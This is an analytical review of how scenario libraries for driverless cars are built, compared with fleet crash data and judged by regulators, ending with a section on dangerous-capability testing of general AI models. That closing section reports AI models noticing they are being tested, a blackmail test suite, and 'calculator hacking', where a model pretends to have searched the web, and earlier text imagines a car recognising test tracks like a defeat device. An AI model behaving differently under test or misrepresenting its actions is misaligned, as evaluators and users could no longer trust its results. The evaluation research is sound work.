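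Waymo's check fits neither extreme by that measure. The library covered 75% of the events, and nearly half of the rest involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways. This clustering supports iterative updating, with developers adding what their cars encounter. The most common gaps tend to appear first, so early additions should help most. But the check included only events common enough to appear in one testing campaign, so it could have missed a heavy tail of much rarer hazards.

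An ADS also does not need a separate rule for every hazard. A car that stops for any large object in its lane can handle a mattress or a fallen ladder without having encountered either. One fix may remove thousands of kinds of surprise, but the table is based on each fix removing only one.

However, general rules can conflict. Waymo's cars passed school buses because of a rule against obstructing them, and some entered closed lanes because they prioritized avoiding other hazards. Each rule is sensible on its own. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as developers add rules, so part of the heavy tail may come from interactions between the ADS's own rules.

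Iterative updating also depends on finding failures and fixing them without creating new ones. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, automate part of the search. A vision-language model suggests a cause for each recorded failure, a language model groups the causes, and the system flags failures that fit no group. The suggested causes matched expert labels in 76% of simulated robot failures and 57% of real ones, as judged by another language model. For driving, the researchers used dashcam videos of crashes but had no large set of expert labels for comparison. The method can reduce the work of sorting failures, but only after they have occurred and been recorded.

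Even a large fleet would take a long time to find a hazard that appears once per billion miles. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, driving a billion miles would take almost ten years. A larger fleet would find the hazard sooner, but usually still in public traffic.

Someone must therefore decide whether the cars should keep driving while engineers work on a fix. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide this once it has proof that its cars are breaking road rules. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman notes that the company could also have put safety drivers back in the cars. Waymo did narrow its operational design domain (ODD) for floods and closed freeway lanes, which keeps the cars away from those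 hazards until a fix is ready.

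## Do driverless cars crash in the ways the libraries lead one to expect?

A single incident can reveal a hazard missing from a library, but it takes many crashes to test whether the library includes hazards in the right proportions. Developers who use human crash records to decide what to test assume that an automated car will meet the same conflicts as a human driver, in roughly the same proportions. American operators have now reported enough crashes to check that assumption.

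NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of vehicles with driving automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, calls it the only national requirement of its kind.

### Comparing the mix of crashes

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) assembled 2,450 separate incidents from these reports, dating from 2021 to August 2026. Of these, 828 happened from 2021 to 2024, the years for which they can be compared with human drivers' crashes in CRSS, the national sample of police-reported crashes. In 576 of the 828, the car had no human driver on board.

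Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify each crash by CRSS crash type from the operator's description. Jang then divided each type's share of driverless crashes by its share of human crashes, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio was 0.23 to 0.46 for turn-across-path crashes, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, and 0.19 to 0.56 for single-vehicle crashes, depending on the rules for which crashes to count.

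In the 2004 typology, the leading control-loss and road-departure scenarios, which often involve only one vehicle, accounted for 27% of functional years lost. Driverless cars seem to have comparatively few crashes of that kind, which matters for anyone who weights a library by human harm.

In rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers as a whole the ratio is 1, because every two-car rear-end crash has one driver in each role. Jang uses the number of times a car is struck as a stand-in for its exposure, a method called quasi-induced exposure. The method is unreliable if the car's own driving, such as abrupt braking, makes other drivers hit it more often. Jang found no sign of this. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the automated cars were stationary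 at impact, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones. This is a weak check, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be rolling when the next car hits it.

### Which differences survive the problems in the data?

Until June 2025, the order covered almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Jang therefore kept only crashes serious enough for police records, using two definitions. The first requires an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and 243 of the 828 crashes met it. The second requires that a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, and 230 met it, or 295 with the doubtful cases.

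Tows turned out to be a poor measure of severity. In the full set, the automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle needed a tow in just 159. Fleet operators collect a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang repeated the analysis counting only the other party's tows, and two striking differences disappeared:

| Apparent difference | First estimate | After a check |
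|---|---|---|
| Backing crashes | 10.3 times the human share | No cases left |
| Sideswipes in the same direction | 2.2 times | 0.34 times |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 0.19 to 0.56 times | 0.16 to 0.48 times, correcting for coding errors |
| Turn-across-path crashes | 0.23 to 0.46 times | At most 0.57 to 0.76 times, but above 1 in a reweighted comparison |
| Crashes with any injury | 28%, against 66% for human drivers | 44%, counting only occupied automated cars |

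The language model's crash types matched the reports' structured fields in only 74% of the cases that Jang could score. The model identified all 59 single-vehicle crashes recorded in those fields but wrongly classified some other crashes as single-vehicle, so the true share of single-vehicle crashes is even lower than the model's results indicate.

No structured field identifies turn-across-path crashes, so Jang counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn, which gives an upper limit without relying on the model. The resulting ratio is below 1 against ordinary CRSS data, but it rises to 1.24 when Jang reweights the human crashes to match the conditions in which the automated cars operate. The shortage of turn-across-path crashes is therefore less certain than the shortage of single-vehicle crashes.

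The model's output also tended to match the operators' accounts. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang used the contact data, not the model's output, for the rear-end ratio.

Most of the driverless crashes here are Waymo's. Waymo leaves the driver field as "none", whereas Cruise entered a remote operator, so selecting only "none" gives 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Even under the broader definition, 79% of the crashes are Waymo's. Excluding Waymo gives a similar rear-end ratio, 0.143, but its confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.45.

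### How a crash type can fall in rate and rise in share

Jang's method cannot show whether automated cars crash more or less often, because that requires mileage. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had mileage for one company, Waymo. They read the crash descriptions and judged 159 of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 to be possibly police-reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

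Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did with human-driven cars. Yet these crashes made up 20% of Waymo's total (13 of 64) and only 11% of the human total (96,452 of 900,509). The share nearly doubled because the rate fell by less than the overall rate did:

$$\frac{\text{Waymo's share}}{\text{human share}} = \frac{\text{rate ratio for this type}}{\text{rate ratio for all crashes}} = \frac{0.60}{0.32} \approx 1.9$$

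With only 13 crashes, the 0.60 could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.03. Still, the mileage data make Jang's rear-end result more credible. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. That estimate doesn't depend on how often other vehicles hit Waymo's cars, though it is based on two crashes.

Waymo's figures through June 2026 cover more than five times as many miles and show a much larger change in the mix. They count crashes in which anyone was hurt, on surface streets, whoever was at fault. The "expected" column is the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance, with an allowance for crashes they do not report. The totals come from Waymo's overall rates, and the table leaves out some smaller types:

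| Injury crashes, by type | Expected | Waymo | Change in rate | Share of expected | Share of Waymo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% | 39% | 8% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | 17% | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | 9% | 4% |
| Single-vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | 7% | 1% |
| Secondary (following an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | −59% | 5% | 13% |
| All injury crashes | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | 100% | 100% |

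Front-to-rear crashes fell by almost half, but their share of all crashes rose from a sixth to nearly half. A library weighted by how often human drivers have each type of crash would give junctions more than twice as much weight as front-to-rear conflicts, but Waymo's cars had nearly six times as many front-to-rear injury crashes as junction ones. Jang notes that Kusano and colleagues had already found the largest reduction at junctions in a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles. That study covered the same fleet at an earlier stage, so it isn't independent confirmation.

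The IIHS study does not show the same drop at junctions. T-bone and angle crashes made up 36% of Waymo's crashes in that study and 29% of human ones, but with a sample of 64, that gap could be due to chance. The categories also differ, and the study includes crashes without injuries, so perhaps the junction crashes that remain are mostly minor. The small sample can also mislead about cyclists. Waymo's cyclist crash rate was 19% above the human one based on only three crashes, while the newer data show 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes than expected.

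### Why an automated car changes its own risks

In the earlier formula, a crash type's share depends on exposure to the situation and on how often the driver fails in it. Replacing the driver changes both. An ADS does not drink, fall asleep or look at a phone, which probably explains much of the fall in single-vehicle crashes. Many of its faults, such as misreading a closed lane, break traffic rules without causing a crash, so they rarely appear in crash data.

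The faults may differ between systems. Among driverless crashes that may have been reportable to police, 12% of Cruise's and 2% of Waymo's happened while a vehicle was backing up, and 29% of Cruise's and 17% of Waymo's were T-bone crashes. Where and when the two fleets drove may explain part of the difference. San Francisco was the site of 78% of the Cruise crashes and 39% of the Waymo crashes.

An ADS also changes what other drivers have to deal with. Jang found that automated cars were far more often stationary when another vehicle hit them, or they hit it, in several kinds of crash:

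| Crash type | Automated car stationary at impact | Human-driven car stationary at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 65% | 6% |
| One vehicle turns into the other's path | 42% | 5% |
| Straight crossing paths | 20% | 0.4% |

The car may have stopped in time to make an unavoidable crash less severe, or it may have stopped where nobody expected it to. The two explanations call for opposite changes to the software, and the percentages don't show which is correct. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but leaves out those in which nothing touches the Waymo, such as when two other cars collide as they swerve around it.

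The same feedback can alter exposure before any crash occurs. If an ADS leaves a longer gap to the car ahead, for example, more drivers may cut in, but with more room to spare. Cut-ins recorded around human drivers could then understate how often an ADS meets cut-ins and overstate how tight they are. Some of the change in crash mix also comes from where Waymo sends its cars (the ODD) rather than from better driving. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human crashes.

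### Turning, dawn and dusk

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), a widely cited study, seems to contradict Jang. It matched each of 548 ADS crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same or similar places, days and times. It reports that ADS crashes occur 1.98 times as often as human-driven ones when the car is turning, and 5.25 times as often at dawn or dusk.

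Those figures are odds ratios calculated only from crashes, so they compare the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers have 10 turning crashes and 90 others, while automated cars have 4 and 18. The odds that a crash involves turning are twice as high for the automated cars (4 to 18, against 10 to 90), even though they have 60% fewer turning crashes.

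The two studies also define turning differently. If an automated car hesitates halfway through a turn and the driver behind runs into it, Abdel-Aty and Ding count this as a turning crash, while Jang counts it as a rear-end crash. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that overcautious turns lead to such crashes. The turning result, with a confidence interval of 1.42 to 2.78, is a good reason to put more turns into a library, including ones with a vehicle close behind.

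The dawn and dusk result is less reliable. In the unmatched data, which also include cars with driver assistance, only 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. At that share, about 19 of the 548 matched crashes would have happened at dawn or dusk. Matching by time of day also removes most of the variation in light, so the estimate, with an interval from 2.55 to 10.79, depends on sets in which crashes at similar times received different lighting codes. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that changing light confuses the sensors, but they did not test this. Low sun still belongs in a library, because a few simulated or staged tests could settle the question more easily than waiting for crashes.

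In the wider data, a person was driving in 72% of the cases where an ADS-equipped car hit another vehicle from behind. If the matched sample has a similar mix of human and automated driving, it partly reflects the behaviour of test drivers.

### What a library needs from the fleets

Many of the crashes still fit the old lists of crash types. Li and colleagues applied the revised typology to California's reports and found 24 of its 36 scenarios among 322 crashes in autonomous mode. This is weak evidence of coverage, though, because a crash in which the car drags a pedestrian after the first impact would still count as a pedestrian crash.

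Fleet data can supply better proportions for a library, but copying the fleet's crash mix would be a mistake. Waymo had only 15 injury crashes at junctions, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, but conflicts there may be just as common. A developer who cut junction tests because of that figure could miss a new software release that handles those conflicts worse. Developers need counts of all the conflicts the cars meet, including those that end harmlessly, along with the speeds, gaps and software version for each.

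Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that operators must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Backing crashes made up nearly eight times as large a share of Cruise's crashes as of Waymo's, so Cruise's rate of backing crashes would have matched Waymo's only if its overall crash rate had been about an eighth as high. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the high share came from a fault in backing and how much from a low rate of other crashes.

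Teoh and colleagues want operators to report monthly mileage by location, with supervised and driverless miles separated, and to use the same crash-type codes as CRSS in their reports. Coding the descriptions by hand cannot keep pace with the fleets. NHTSA analysts had to work through 1,493 crashes for *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026). Researchers could use the mileage to calculate each operator's crash rate by type, but they would still need the operators' driving logs to separate how often a conflict arises from how often the car fails in it.

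## What must a developer show regulators about scenario coverage?

Fleet crash data come too late to help a regulator decide whether to allow a new automated car on the road. In Europe and Japan, a public authority must certify a design before the manufacturer can sell it, a process called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in if it finds a defect. Under both systems, someone has to judge whether the tests covered enough scenarios.

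Four sets of rules show how regulators approach this:

| Rules | Who chooses the scenarios | Must the developer justify their frequencies? | Audit and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (2021), automated lane keeping | The regulation lists the tests, and the authority's testers choose exact values | No | Audit of safety management; reports of critical incidents |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles | The regulation sets a minimum, the manufacturer generates the rest, and the authority chooses test values | Not explicitly, but parameter values need evidence | Audit certificate valid for up to three years; incident and yearly reports |
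| UN Regulation 185 and its twin, Global Technical Regulation 26 (2026) | The manufacturer, by a documented method | Not in the main provisions on coverage | Audit, safety case and continuous monitoring |
| China's mandatory standard (2026) | Not specified in the ministry's summary | Not specified in the summary | Safety assurance throughout the product's life |

### A limit based on braking

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" comes from UN Regulation 157. Its guidance uses a model of an attentive driver, not the frequency of each situation, to determine which collisions are preventable.

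The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) takes a similar approach to cut-ins. The ADS must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other vehicle enters the lane, is above

$$TTC = \frac{v_{rel}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v_{rel}$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ is the deceleration the vehicle can achieve (6 metres per second squared for most vehicles), $\rho$ is a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 20 km/h the limit is 0.71 seconds, or a gap of 3.9 metres. At 60 km/h it is 1.64 seconds, or 27 metres. For a bus with standing passengers, who would fall if it braked hard, $\beta$ is only 2.4, so the bus is excused from more tight cut-ins.

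Unlike de Gelder and Op den Camp's foreseeable ranges, the EU limit does not depend on traffic data. But a car that meets it could still have many collisions if tighter cut-ins are common where it drives, and the test does not measure how common they are.

For hazards outside the fixed list, the manufacturer must generate its own scenarios from data and expert analysis, and document the method. It must also support its parameter values with evidence such as recorded driving or crash research. Under the regulation, the manufacturer should not limit values for critical scenarios to those already in databases, which helps cover situations missing from recorded driving.

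The regulation involves scenario frequencies only indirectly, through a suggested overall target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure. To calculate such a rate from scenario results, a manufacturer needs to know how often its vehicles encounter each scenario. Otherwise, by Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, it would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets the target.

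The minimum tests include roadworks marked with cones and an officer signalling the car to stop, both of which later caused trouble for Waymo in the United States. Flooded roads and stopped school buses are not on the list, though an authority can add them. Even a listed hazard may get only a few trials, and a car that handles one arrangement of cones may drive through another.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a March 2026 amendment, lets manufacturers sell cars with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, where earlier rules capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. Several of its tests place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A system that cannot detect a crawling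 toddler could therefore pass with a larger dummy, unless the authority objects or adds a test of its own.

### The new UN rules: coverage, but by whose measure?

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), identical texts will come under two treaties. Countries in the first treaty recognise each other's approvals. The United States and China belong only to the second, which has no mutual recognition. Regulation 185, the version under the first treaty, is not yet in force. Under a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), member countries have six months to object, and blocking the regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of them.

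The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the drafters chose to rely more on audits, monitoring and a safety case than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post from a company that sells coverage software, quotes the main provisions. The manufacturer must describe how it finds and selects scenarios, and set out the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then check whether simulation, track and road tests together cover enough.

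Foretellix also claims that miles driven do not count as evidence under the regulation. None of the provisions it quotes supports this, and road testing is one of the three kinds of test that assessors must consider.

The bigger difficulty is that the manufacturer proposes both the metric and the target. Coverage scores depend on the list of categories, as de Gelder and colleagues showed. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), under which assessors would consider together the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the type of scenario and compliance with road rules. The proposal warns that none of these is enough on its own. Considering all four would make it harder to hide a gap behind one high percentage, but it would not set a common list of categories or show how often each category occurs.

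Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected to the draft on similar grounds. The rules require an ADS to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to define how to measure that. It also warns that without independent assessment, American safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

China published its own mandatory standard in August 2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers self-driving cars, including those that may ask a person to take over, and requires simulation, closed-site and road tests (China Daily, *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). China's delegate told the UN that the national rules build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions.

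### Turning a list of scenarios into an argument

The international standard ISO 21448 helps developers structure their case for scenario coverage. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when low sun dazzles a camera that is working as designed. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tests each known hazardous scenario and improves the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer also has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance by driving on varied roads or running randomised simulations, and argue from the results that few remain.

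The second half of that argument is much weaker than the first. A developer can show a regulator a test result for every listed scenario, but the evidence about unlisted scenarios is statistical, like the Good-Turing estimate, and depends on where the search took place. GlobalAutoRegs' *SOTIF and ADS Driving Safety Evaluations* (2025) records a Tsinghua University researcher raising the same difficulty at a UN meeting and proposing an index that scores both halves, with requirements that tighten in stages, as vehicle emission limits have.

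ISO 34502 is meant to make a scenario list more convincing by deriving it from what can disturb each part of driving. Glare or a hidden pedestrian can disturb perception, another vehicle cutting in can disturb decisions, and a gust of wind or an icy surface can disturb control of the car. A regulator can then ask about a specific omission, such as spray from lorries, instead of judging whether thousands of scenarios are enough. The argument still fails if the analysis leaves out a type of disturbance, or if the danger comes from a combination that nobody tested.

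Proportions can still matter under both standards. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a related standard on evaluating test cases, includes a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity among its criteria. Developers can therefore document exposure under a recognised standard even where the law does not require it.

### Can the regulator trust the simulator?

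Much of the coverage evidence will come from simulation. But EU approval cannot rest on simulation alone, and the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. The manufacturer must also compare its simulator with real measurements and estimate the uncertainty in the simulation results.

In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international scheme for qualifying these simulators. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes the scheme's three levels, which cover how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the standard to support an application under Regulation 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

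A qualified simulator does not guarantee an adequate scenario library. The simulator could reproduce braking on wet asphalt perfectly while the developer runs only dry-weather scenarios.

### Safety Pool and the choice between open and secret tests

Developers do not have to build every scenario themselves. Safety Pool, a British database run by the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI, held more than 250,000 scenarios by 2023. It keeps them in one shared store, whereas European projects are connecting separate databases. Siddartha Khastgir of Warwick described the access rules in an interview with James (2023), *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained*. Anyone enrolled can use the public section. Organisations can use the restricted section only with credits, which they earn by contributing scenarios and cannot buy.

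Safety Pool scores contributions partly on how unusual they are. That should improve coverage, because contributors gain little by submitting another ordinary cut-in. But estimating exposure requires repeated ordinary cases, so the number of scenarios of each kind in the database is not a reliable guide to how common they are. Khastgir called a representative, complete set of scenarios for each ODD the biggest challenge, and rejected the idea of one "golden set" for every system.

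Sharing scenarios spreads knowledge of hazards, but it also lets developers tune their systems to the test. A regulator could keep its scenarios secret, but outsiders could not then check whether the test was fair or relevant. Safety Pool's restricted section does not prevent tuning, since developers can earn access to it. The EU regulation publishes the kinds of scenario but lets the authority choose the speeds, positions and road curvature for the tests. A developer who knows that the test will include a cut-in, but not how tight it will be, has to build a car that handles the whole range.

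### What happened with emissions tests

Emissions testing shows what can go wrong with a fixed, published test. Until 2017, the European Union measured a new model's fuel consumption on rollers in a laboratory, where every car followed the same speed pattern for just under 20 minutes. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that in 2001 cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in the test, and by 2015 about 42% more.

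The test was always gentler than real driving, which explains part of the gap but not why it grew. Manufacturers learned to use the permitted tolerances and to optimise cars for the test's speed pattern, much of it legally. A scenario library can lose its value in the same way if its scenarios stay fixed while the systems tested on them improve more on those scenarios than in real driving.

Volkswagen went further by fitting its diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that detected the laboratory test from signals such as steering wheel position and fully ran the emission controls only during the test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Varying the test's speed pattern would have made it harder to tune cars to the test, but the software could still have detected the laboratory and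 turned the controls fully on. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

A car could recognise a test track from its location, or from the soft dummies that stand in for pedestrians, and behave differently there than on the road. No ADS developer is known to have built such a defeat device, but the possibility gives regulators reason to compare track results with behaviour in service, even when the track tests themselves are good.

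### Who bears the risk that testing leaves?

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that the EU regulation never resolves the uncertainty before approval. The regulation limits where the cars may drive, requires scenario tests, and leaves much of the remaining checking to road tests and monitoring after sale. In Eriksson's view, this makes the public subjects in an experiment with no clear end.

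The regulation's wording gives this some support. A manufacturer that departs from the standard scenario parameters must back its assumptions with in-service data, which it can gather only once cars are on the road. If 1,500 cars, the yearly cap for most uses, each drove 12 hours a day, they would need about four and a half years to complete 30 million hours. If their fatality rate were ten times the suggested target, we would expect six or seven deaths in the first year, and those deaths would be part of the evidence.

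The best reply is that no laboratory can remove this uncertainty, and that waiting also causes harm if the cars are safer than human drivers, as Waymo's injury record suggests. A small fleet with close monitoring limits the harm from a mistake, and near misses or minor crashes can give warning before anyone dies. The EU rules require manufacturers to report critical incidents without delay, and newly discovered hazards within a month if the manufacturer has to modify the system. Yearly reports should give rates per hour or kilometre, which supplies the exposure figures missing from American crash reports.

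That reply is persuasive only if someone acts on the warnings. Waymo's school-bus violations continued for months after the company's first fix. A limit agreed before approval, such as a rate of violations at which the fleet must stop or shrink, would make the experiment easier to defend. People who share the road with the cars also have an interest in seeing the results, but the EU regulation provides only for authorities to share the yearly reports with each other, not to publish them.

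### What outsiders can check

Outsiders may learn little about how a regulator judged a system safe, as a dispute in the Netherlands shows. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Despite its name, this is a driver-assistance system, not an ADS, so it falls under separate UN rules, published on EUR-Lex, under which the driver remains responsible throughout. RDW has since promoted the system's adoption across the EU, but it will not publish how it evaluated the system or why it judged it safe, because it considers those details Tesla's commercial secrets.

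In *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report that Tesla had pressed for this confidentiality since late 2024, citing emails that Reuters obtained through a public-records request. Reuters had earlier reported that Tesla gave European regulators inflated American safety figures. RDW responded that it did not rely on those figures and had done its own "extensive testing" on tracks and public roads, but did not say how it measured performance or safety.

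Outsiders cannot tell which hazards RDW's tests covered, how the system performed or what result would have led to a refusal. They therefore cannot assess the tests' coverage or representativeness, though the tests may have been thorough. Other countries deciding whether to accept the approval may see more of this information than the public does.

Commercial secrecy can protect source code and detailed designs, and a regulator has good reason to hide the exact values it will use in its next test, but neither reason justifies withholding everything about a completed test. RDW could publish the scenario categories, the number of trials and failures in each, and the pass marks without revealing any of that protected information.

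## How are dangerous-capability test suites for general AI built, and what do they sample?

Companies that build general AI models test each new model before release and report the results in a document called a system card, which includes some of the detail that RDW withheld about Tesla. Some of these tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to make a weapon. These evaluations measure the most a model can do, rather than how it behaves in situations it may meet, as driving tests do. Testers therefore use prompting, tools and extra training to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation.

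Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, though it finds this hard to establish with full confidence, and judges that the model has not crossed the higher one.

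Laboratories use several kinds of test to make such judgements:

| Kind of test | Where the items come from | What they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Expert question sets | Specialists in the field | Knowledge that dangerous work requires |
| Agent tasks | Specialist firms, or real software | Stages of a longer dangerous project |
| Trials with people | A scenario that the organisers design | What people with limited expertise could do with the model's help |
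| Red-teaming | Experts, who devise plans while using the model | Plans that a skilled attacker might make |
| Generated conversations | Another AI model | Situations in which a model might misbehave |

### Question sets and agent tasks

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of multiple-choice questions with images, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Human experts average 22% on it, and the AI model Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. But Anthropic's reviewers found that in open-ended work the model rarely had new ideas and sometimes presented guesses as figures, so the questions evidently cover only part of what an expert does.

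In an agent task, the model uses tools to work through many steps. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, just above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for a notable score. Two tasks are a very small sample of what a weapons project might involve. Anthropic also plans to drop a test on DNA-synthesis screening because its automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would fail.

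Outside evaluators can also rely on narrow evidence. METR, a non-profit, tested the next model, Mythos 5.2, and judged it a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable results. METR (2026) based this judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. This evidence supports a claim about checkable tasks in general only if that task is fairly typical of them.

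### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps novices is to give one group the model and a second group only ordinary internet access, then compare their success rates. The difference is called uplift. With small groups, the estimate is imprecise. If 6 of 20 people succeed with the model and 2 of 20 without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 44. The volunteers also stand in for real attackers, who may be more persistent and have far more time.

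For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group ran a different kind of exercise, in which every team had the model. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams had specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the other three. This suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise, although five teams are a small sample and the task was defensive. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not test this.

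*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a later exercise with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the higher threshold but objects that outsiders cannot tell what score would have crossed it.

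### Red-teaming and generated conversations

In red-teaming, experts try to develop a catastrophic plan with the model and then rate how much it helped. On Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, the biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the result depends heavily on who they are and how they use the model.

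Laboratories also use AI models to write test conversations. In Petri, a tool developed by Anthropic, one model plays the user and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Such tests mostly measure what a model tends to do, whereas the other methods focus on what it can do. If the model refuses or remarks that it is being tested, the auditing model can go back and try a different approach, creating a new branch of the conversation. The reported rate of misbehaviour then depends on whether researchers count branches or whole conversations. If each conversation has five independent branches, and the model has a 10% chance of misbehaving in each, the expected rate is 10% per branch, but 41% of conversations will include at least one instance of misbehaviour.

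A test suite can contain many generated conversations but cover very few situations. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), its suite for blackmail and similar behaviour in Claude Haiku 4.5 consisted of many variants of three core scenarios, and the model often remarked that they were tests. Anthropic left out the full results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real extreme situations.

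### Tests built from real conversations

Testers can start from real conversations instead of inventing situations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of replies with each label to forecast how often that misbehaviour will occur after release, then check the forecast against real traffic.

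They applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared the simulation with OpenAI's older tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across the releases, there were 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate of misbehavior had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the older tests in 7. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, though, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one, and it was most useful for the categories that changed.

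The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. They estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold.

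The check uses the same grader to label replies before and after release, so any misbehaviour the grader fails to detect is missing from both figures. The figures can therefore agree closely while both are too low, and more data would not fix this.

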